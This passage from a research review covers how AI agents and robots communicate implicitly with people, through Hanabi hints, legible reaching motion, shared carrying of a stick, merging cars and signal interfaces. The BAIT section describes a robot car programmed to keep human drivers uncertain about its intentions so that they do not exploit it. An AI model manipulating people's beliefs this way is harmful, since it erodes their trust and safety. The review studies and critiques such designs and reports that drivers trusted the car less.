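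| 4 | 22.3% | 2.5% | +19.9 |
| 5 | 24.1% | 2.4% | +21.7 |

Agents at higher levels play cards that look riskier going by the hints' literal content, yet they fail less often than the level-1 agent. Failures drop mostly between levels 1 and 2. After that, the gap grows because the agents take on more apparent risk while their failure rate stays about the same. The gap is not mathematically guaranteed to rise with each level, so its steady increase is good evidence that it responds to inference beyond the literal content, although there is only one trained agent per level. AI agents can also have gaps almost as large as those of human pairs, so a small gap is not a general feature of AI play.

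The level-1 agent also shows how positive and negative gaps can cancel out. When it moved first with a level-5 partner, its gap was −19.5 points on cards that no hint had pointed out, +2.5 on cards that one hint had pointed out and +0.3 on the rest. The first group was only 4% of plays, but that was enough to offset the others and leave an overall gap of +0.1 points. An overall gap near zero therefore doesn't mean that the partner's actions conveyed nothing beyond their literal content.

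Fukushima and colleagues also paired their own version of Full with language models, in games that stopped after 30 rounds. Full's gap was positive with all five set-ups, from +11.8 points with Qwen3.6-A3B to +37.8 with GPT-5.4-mini reasoning in writing before each move. The models' choices therefore gave Full more information than their literal content did. It is unclear whether the models understood Full's hints. In 96% of its plays, GPT-5.4 chose a card that was certain to be playable, so its gap had to be close to zero. GPT-5.4-mini without written reasoning took more risks, and 77% of its 56 uncertain plays failed, compared with a predicted 72%.

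### The gap, the score and people's ratings

The size of the gap depends on which cards a player risks, so it does not measure an amount of information. The gap can never exceed the predicted failure rate, so a careful player whose predicted failure rate is 5% cannot have a gap above 5 points, however much the partner's hints convey. Human pairs reached 83% of the maximum possible gap, and people with Outer reached only 15%.

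A larger gap doesn't mean better play, either. Full's own plays with human partners had a gap of +16.9 points, but 15.4% of them failed. Intentional's plays had a gap of zero and almost never failed, because it played only cards it was sure of.

Under the strict scoring rule, games with Intentional averaged 12.1 points, those with Full 7.2 and those with Outer 2.9. Teams with Full lost all their lives in 61% of games, compared with 26% for teams with Intentional. But when they survived, teams with Full averaged 18.5 points and teams with Intentional 16.4. Full would act on an uncertain hint, which led to higher scores in some games and total failure in others. Eger and colleagues' original analysis let teams keep their points after losing all their lives, which makes Full look better.

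Fukushima and colleagues did not collect ratings, so their study cannot show whether people trust an agent more or find it more predictable when the gap is larger. In the 2017 survey, people who rated an agent's play as more intentional also tended to enjoy playing with it more (rank correlation 0.45) and to rate its skill higher (0.52). A rank correlation of 1 would mean that both ratings put people in exactly the same order. As in other questionnaire studies, people's general impression of the agent, good or bad, could explain part of these correlations.

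The public data include survey answers for participants' first games, so a researcher could compare each person's ratings with the gap in that game. The test would be weak because one game contains few plays, and the first games used only five fixed deck orders, which violates the first condition of the proof. The survey also did not ask about trust or predictability.

### Recordings without literal hints

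In principle, researchers could calculate a similar gap for any task with clear successes and failures, if they can work out how often a partner who took every signal literally would fail. Working that out is much harder outside Hanabi. For example, when a robot hands someone a cup, its movement has no literal content that a program could compute exactly.

One alternative for such recordings is transfer entropy, which measures how much one partner's past behaviour helps to predict the other's next action, beyond what the other's own past already predicts. If A is the robot's behaviour and B the person's, its simplest form is

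I(Bₜ₊₁;Aₜ|Bₜ)

where t is the current moment. Suppose a robot and a person walk side by side in step, each alternating left and right. The robot's current step predicts the person's next step perfectly, so the mutual information between the two, which is what instantaneous coordination measures, is one bit. The transfer entropy is zero, because the person's own last step predicts the next one just as well.

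Transfer entropy can separate influence from a shared rhythm. But like instantaneous coordination, it uses no hidden state, so it cannot show whether the person read the robot's movement correctly.

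## Experiments with people: making an agent more or less informative

The eight Hanabi agents that Siu and colleagues asked people to rate in 2025 differed in entropy, but also in skill, training and the mistakes they made. A correlation between entropy and the ratings can't show which of these differences people cared about. An experimenter can instead take one agent, change how much its behaviour reveals, and have each person work with every version in varying order. If people then guess better with one version or trust it more, and the difference is too large to be chance, the change caused it.

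It is harder to say exactly what changed, because a robot can only reveal more by moving differently, and the new movement may also be safer, slower or more considerate. The experiments are also small. Those in which people met a robot or sat at a steering wheel had 11 to 40 participants, and most trials lasted about a minute or less.

### Guessing which cup a robot wants

In their earliest tests of legible motion, Dragan's team showed people online videos of a reaching robot. Viewers inferred the goal more easily from legible motion, but they didn't have to act on it. In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (2015), Dragan, Bauman and colleagues gave people a task that depended on inferring the robot's goal. Eighteen participants prepared tea orders with a two-armed robot. The robot fetched one of four coloured cups, and the person collected ingredients from bins of the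 same colour, so they could start as soon as they knew which cup the robot was reaching for.

Each person worked with three kinds of motion. Predictable motion took the most efficient path to the cup, and legible motion exaggerated the path to make the goal clear. Functional motion merely reached the cup without hitting anything, often by a strange route. All the movements took the same time. For one order, where the possible cups stood close together, the researchers timed how long each person took to name the right colour or reach for the right bin.

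People identified the cup 33% sooner with legible motion than with predictable motion, and 17 of the 18 participants were faster with legible motion. They were by far the slowest with functional motion. On another order, where the cups were far apart, legible and predictable motion did equally well, as the theory implies, because a direct path already makes the goal clear when the goals lie in different directions.

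People lost much of the head start before the end of the task. Fifteen people finished sooner with legible motion than with predictable motion, but the average difference was no longer significant. Video recordings showed that some people identified the correct cup early but didn't fully rely on their inference, and hesitated while they looked back at the robot to check.

The questionnaires included questions on trust, comfort, fluency and the robot's capability. Participants rated functional motion significantly lower than the other two types on every scale. The ratings show the harm misleading motion can do, including to trust (one participant said the robot "tricked me"). But the researchers had generated several functional paths and picked the least legible one, so an ordinary path planner would usually do better.

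Legible motion tended to get higher ratings than predictable motion, but none of these differences was significant. When the researchers asked people directly which version they preferred, found easiest and were fastest with, legible motion did significantly better, and 12 of the 18 preferred it overall. With so few people, the study could easily have missed a modest effect on trust.

Surprisingly, people tended to rate the exaggerated path as more predictable, even though it departs from what people expect of an efficient robot. Ratings of predictability and legibility had a correlation of 0.91, and some participants even described the exaggerated path as "direct" or "efficient". Dragan and colleagues concluded that people had rationalised the exaggerated motion, feeling that they would have expected it because it made their job easier.

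To check this, the researchers showed videos to 16 people online who were not making tea themselves. They chose the efficient path as closer to what they expected about 70% of the time. Eleven out of 16 people would not be a significant majority, so the reported significance probably depends on counting several choices from each person. The explanation is still plausible, and it matters for any study in which people rate how predictable an agent is, because someone who has just worked with the agent may instead be rating how easily they inferred its goal.

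### Crowded tables and poor views

A robot's target is easy to guess when there are only a few well-spaced objects. In *Through the Clutter*, Schmidt-Wolf, Becker and colleagues (2024) had 40 people watch Baxter robots reach for an object on a table that held either five objects in a row or twenty crowded together. The robot stopped partway through each movement, and people ranked their guesses about its target. If all the objects are equally likely, identifying the target takes 2.3 bits of information with five objects and 4.3 bits with twenty.

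The study compared two ways of planning legible motion. An established method kept the robot's hand high until it was above the target and then lowered it. The researchers' new method steered the hand around the other objects. With five objects, people guessed the target about equally well with both methods. With twenty, their first guesses were further from the target with both methods, but significantly closer with the new method than with the established one. A ranking of methods tested with few objects may therefore not hold when there are many.

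The crowded table had both more objects and less space between them, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two. It also had no condition in which the robot just moved efficiently, so it cannot show whether either method helps in clutter. Many participants found the new method's sharp turns confusing and recommended straight lines instead.

People may also miss the informative part of a movement because they are looking elsewhere. *Observer-Aware Legibility for Social Navigation* (Taylor, Mamantov and Admoni, 2022) tested paths designed for a particular person's view. In an online study, 300 people each watched 60 videos of a robot waiter, filmed from five seats around a restaurant table. As each video played, they moved a slider to rate how likely the robot was to be coming to their table rather than another.

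Some paths maximised the usual legibility score, which assumes the observer sees everything. Others used a score tailored to one seat, which weighted each part of the path by how near it came to the centre of that person's view. A person in the seat with the worst view could see the robot 25% of the time with the usual score and about 43% of the time with the tailored one.

Viewers in seats with poor views settled on the right table earlier when the path was tailored to them, while those with good views gained little or nothing. Tailored paths to the viewer's own table also caused more "moments of confusion", in which a viewer who had formed an opinion became unsure again. In one seat, the average rose from 0.38 per video to 0.81.

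Viewers in the seat with the worst view were confused mostly just after the robot made a sharp turn. They apparently thought it was about to pass them. The legibility formula estimates the probability of each goal from how efficiently the robot is approaching it, and it favored the viewer's table throughout because the robot was always closer to that table. When asked how they had decided, 158 participants mentioned the robot's direction, and only 63 mentioned its distance from the tables. The formula seems to have used the wrong cue for many viewers, and Taylor and colleagues suggest basing the observer model on the robot's heading instead.

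### Carrying a stick around an obstacle

In the cup, table and restaurant experiments, the robot did not respond to the person. *Implicit Communication in Human-Robot Collaborative Transport* (Yang and Mavrogiannis, 2025) studies a task in which each partner affects the other. A person and a wheeled robot hold opposite ends of a light stick and carry it past an obstacle. They can go left or right, but they have to agree on a side without discussing it.

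The robot's program estimates the person's belief entropy, meaning their remaining uncertainty about which side the pair will take. It starts from the stick's position. If w is the fraction of a full turn that the stick has made around the obstacle, counted as positive for the right-hand side, then

P(right) = 0.5 + 2w

with the result kept between 0 and 1. Once the stick has swung 45 degrees around the right-hand side, w is 1/8 and the probability of "right" is 75%, so the entropy has fallen from 1 bit to 0.81. The program then updates this probability by Bayes' rule, using the latest movements of both partners.

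The robot chooses its movements by minimising a function that combines distance to the goal, closeness to the obstacle and the entropy. For comparison, the researchers ran the same program with the weight on entropy set to zero. This is an unusually clean test because the two robots differ only in that term. A third robot followed a path that a neural network had predicted from human demonstrations. Each of the 24 participants made three trips with each robot.

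| | With entropy term | Without entropy term | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful trips | 98.6% | 88.9% | 51.4% |
| Time for successful trips | 28.5 s | 28.9 s | 25.0 s |
| Fluency (out of 7) | 5.73 | 4.64 | 3.67 |
| Competence (out of 9) | 6.06 | 5.15 | 4.02 |
| Discomfort (out of 9) | 2.15 | 2.86 | 3.22 |
| Warmth (out of 9) | 3.44 | 3.12 | 2.99 |

With the entropy term, pairs succeeded on 71 of 72 trips, compared with 64 without it. People also rated the robot as significantly more fluent and competent, and felt less discomfort. The term had no significant effect on time or warmth. The researchers had expected people to make more sudden movements without it, but found no significant difference in their acceleration. The robot moved at no more than 0.3 metres per second, which gave people plenty of time to change course.

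The robot without the entropy term often headed straight for the goal and then tried to pass the obstacle on the opposite side from its partner. One participant called it "a bad teammate that only does what they think is right". With the term, the robot swung wide early, which showed its partner where it was going.

However, swinging wide also keeps the stick away from the obstacle, which could prevent collisions even if the person had no idea what the robot intended. The estimated entropy fell faster with the term, but this is a weak check because the robot's program was minimising that estimate. Asking people partway through which side they expected to take would have tested the estimate directly.

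The ratings have a similar problem. Before participants rated the robot, the researchers told them how many of their trips had succeeded, so some of the difference in perceived competence may reflect that number. The questionnaire did not ask about trust.

### A car that keeps drivers guessing

People and robots do not always want the same thing. A driver who knows that a robot car will always give way can refuse to let it merge. In *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*, Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues (July 2026) tested a robot car that can raise or lower the driver's uncertainty about what it will do. The robot car starts ahead of the driver in the next lane and tries to merge in front of them. The merge succeeds if the driver holds back.

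Let φ be the program's estimate of the driver's belief about the car, from 0 ("it will push in") to 1 ("it will give way"). H is the entropy of this belief in bits. The program uses two costs:

influence cost = wₑ(1 − H)² + w_d φ²

trust cost = wₑH² + w_d(1 − φ)²

The influence cost uses a weight of 0.8 on entropy (wₑ) and 0.2 on direction (w_d). The trust cost uses 0.9 and 0.1. The table gives the costs for three beliefs.

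| Driver's belief that the car will give way | Entropy | Influence cost | Trust cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.47 bits | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| 50% | 1 bit | 0.05 | 0.93 |
| 90% | 0.47 bits | 0.39 | 0.20 |

A car that minimises the influence cost keeps the driver unsure whether it will give way, ideally putting the chance at about one in three. A car that minimises the trust cost acts to make the driver certain that it will. A third version switches between the two, becoming unpredictable if fewer than 60% of its last five merges succeeded or if φ exceeds 0.7, and transparent again when neither is true. In all three versions, the program first rules out manoeuvres that are too likely to end in a collision or a failed merge.

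Thirty people drove in a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. Each faced 20 merges in a row with each version, in an order that varied between people, and then rated the car on a seven-point scale. The table gives the median ratings.

| Rating | Transparent | Switching | Unpredictable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted the car to behave safely | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Felt comfortable | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Felt tense or uneasy | 3 | 5 | 5 |

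People trusted the switching car significantly more than the unpredictable one. They also learned to exploit the transparent car, advancing further in their lane over the 20 merges instead of letting it in. The switching car limited this behavior about as well as the unpredictable one, although a non-significant difference among 30 people does not prove that the two were equal.

The transparent car produced lower belief entropy, but it also gave way more, as its cost function encouraged it to, so the experiment can't show how much each difference contributed to people's trust. The trust question was whether the car would "behave safely", and a car that gives way is safer to drive beside even if nobody can predict it.

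Mun and colleagues tested a car that separates them, but only in simulation. It minimised wₑH² + w_d φ², so it tried to make the driver certain that it would push in. The simulated drivers advanced about as far with it as with the transparent car that gives way (1,963 and 1,958 in the simulator's units), and much further than with the unpredictable car (1,534). The researchers concluded that the car's influence depends on how predictable it is, whether the driver expects it to push in or give way.

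The researchers made that result likely by programming the simulated drivers to become cautious when their belief entropy exceeded 0.75 bits and aggressive when it stayed below 0.70. A driver who remained 85% sure that the car would push in has an entropy of 0.61 bits, so this rule makes that driver aggressive, whereas a real person with the same belief would probably brake. The simulation also could not measure human trust.

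People would have to drive alongside the assertive but transparent car to settle whether trust comes from predictability or from giving way. If they trusted it about as much as the car that gives way, predictability would be the reason. If they trusted it as little as the unpredictable car, the reason would be giving way.

The study also did not measure the drivers' beliefs directly. The program inferred φ from the drivers' actions, the gap between the cars, and how fast the gap was closing. The researchers checked these estimates against values they got by fitting much the same model to the recorded drives, but this check cannot show whether the model itself is wrong. A fourth rating, of whether people "could anticipate" what the car would do next, is better evidence. Its median was 6 for the transparent car and 4 for the switching car, a significant difference.

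Even that is a person's opinion of how well they can predict. A stricter test is to ask people for predictions and count how many are right. Shimizu, Maes and colleagues (2026) do this with a four-legged robot. People watch short videos of the robot and predict its next action. The robot gives no signal, one signal, several that agree or several that conflict. The signals include lights, text and sound as well as expressive movement, so the design can show whether people still read the movement when another signal contradicts it.

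### Hints that imply more than they state

When an agent chooses actions to reduce its partner's uncertainty, the result depends on how it calculates that uncertainty. In Hanabi, Eger and colleagues had already found that people scored higher with an agent that chose hints for their likely effect than with one that looked for something new to say. *Implicit Communication of Actionable Information in Human-AI teams* (Liang, Proft and colleagues, 2019) made a closely related comparison between an agent that chose hints by implicature, which is what a listener concludes from a speaker's choice to say something, and one that chose hints to reduce entropy. An agent that counts only the literal information in its hints may mislead people as Outer did, because it ignores whether the cards it points out are playable.

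In the 246 surveys the researchers collected, 41% of people who played with the implicature agent thought their partner was human, compared with 24% of those who played with the entropy-reducing agent. If the surveys were split about evenly and each came from a different person, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 5 to 29 percentage points. So the effect is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

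People can take a partner for a human without understanding or trusting it. They might also base that judgment on the partner's mistakes or on how well the game went. Still, the result shows that players notice something about hints beyond how much uncertainty they remove.

An agent doesn't need to give up literal information to communicate by convention. In the games between human partners that Fukushima and colleagues analysed, hints ruled out an average of 40.7% of the remaining possible identities of the receiver's cards. That is slightly more than any of Eger and colleagues' three agents achieved, and the human players also read a great deal into each other's hints.

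### Measuring what people do with the information

Most of the measures in these experiments describe the agent's behaviour or a model of its partner. Christie and Losey (2023), in *LIMIT*, apply mutual information to the person's behaviour instead. Their method trains an interface that knows a hidden fact θ, such as where somebody's phone is, and can communicate it only through signals such as lights. If S is the state and A is the person's action, the interface should maximise

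I(A;θ|S) = H(A|S) − H(A|S,θ)

This measure has the same form as action information, but A is now the receiver's action. Since people can learn about θ only from the signals, their actions can't carry more information about it than the signals do. A high value therefore requires both an informative signal and a person who responds to it, whereas action information can be high even if nobody is watching.

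A person can respond incorrectly and still score as high on this measure as someone who responds correctly. If somebody always walks right when the lights mean "left", their actions carry just as much information about the phone as if they had walked left. Christie and Losey acknowledge this and rely on people to notice their mistake and change how they read the lights. They also point out that in some tasks the best action stays the same when the hidden fact changes, so a person who understands the signal perfectly would score zero.

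It is impractical to calculate this quantity exactly when positions and signals vary continuously, so the method trains three neural networks on a substitute:

- A model of the person predicts their action from the state and the signal.
- The interface chooses a signal from the state and the hidden fact.
- A decoder tries to work out the hidden fact from the actions that the model predicts.

Training reduces both the difference between the predicted and real actions and the difference between the decoded and true facts. The decoder can succeed only if different facts lead to different actions. Training gives more weight to recent rounds than old ones because people keep changing how they interpret the signals.

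In an online test, 37 people looked at two coloured bars and guessed the position of a hidden phone. They then saw the right answer and tried again, for nine rounds with each of two interfaces. Their guesses were significantly closer with an interface trained by LIMIT than with one that mapped positions to colours at random, and they found the trained interface easier to understand. The trained interface had practised only with simulated people and did not adapt to the participants, so the test shows that its code was easier for a newcomer to learn but doesn't show whether it could adjust to a real person.

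Eleven people then tried versions that did adapt. In one task, the pitch of a musical note indicated how far to move a robot arm. In another, they carried two strips of lights around a room to find the phone. In a third, they adjusted a robot arm's position while three air bags wrapped around it inflated and deflated. The comparison interface used trial and error to find signals that improved the person's result. Unlike LIMIT, it had access to the person's goal, which gave it an advantage.

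With the lights, people ended up closer to the phone when they used LIMIT, but were not significantly faster. With the sounds and the air bags, they were no more accurate, but they took less time and moved the arm a shorter distance. Across the three tasks, they rated LIMIT's signals more consistent and easier to understand. They also rated the signals more intuitive, but this difference was not significant.

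The significance tests for accuracy and speed counted every round separately, so eleven people supplied 110 comparisons in each of two tasks and 55 in the third. Because rounds with the same person are not independent, the evidence is weaker than the reported p-values suggest. The researchers also measured success by error, distance and time, and did not calculate how much information each person's actions carried. Training for uptake seems to have produced more useful signals, but testing the measure itself would require comparing its value for each person with how well that person did.
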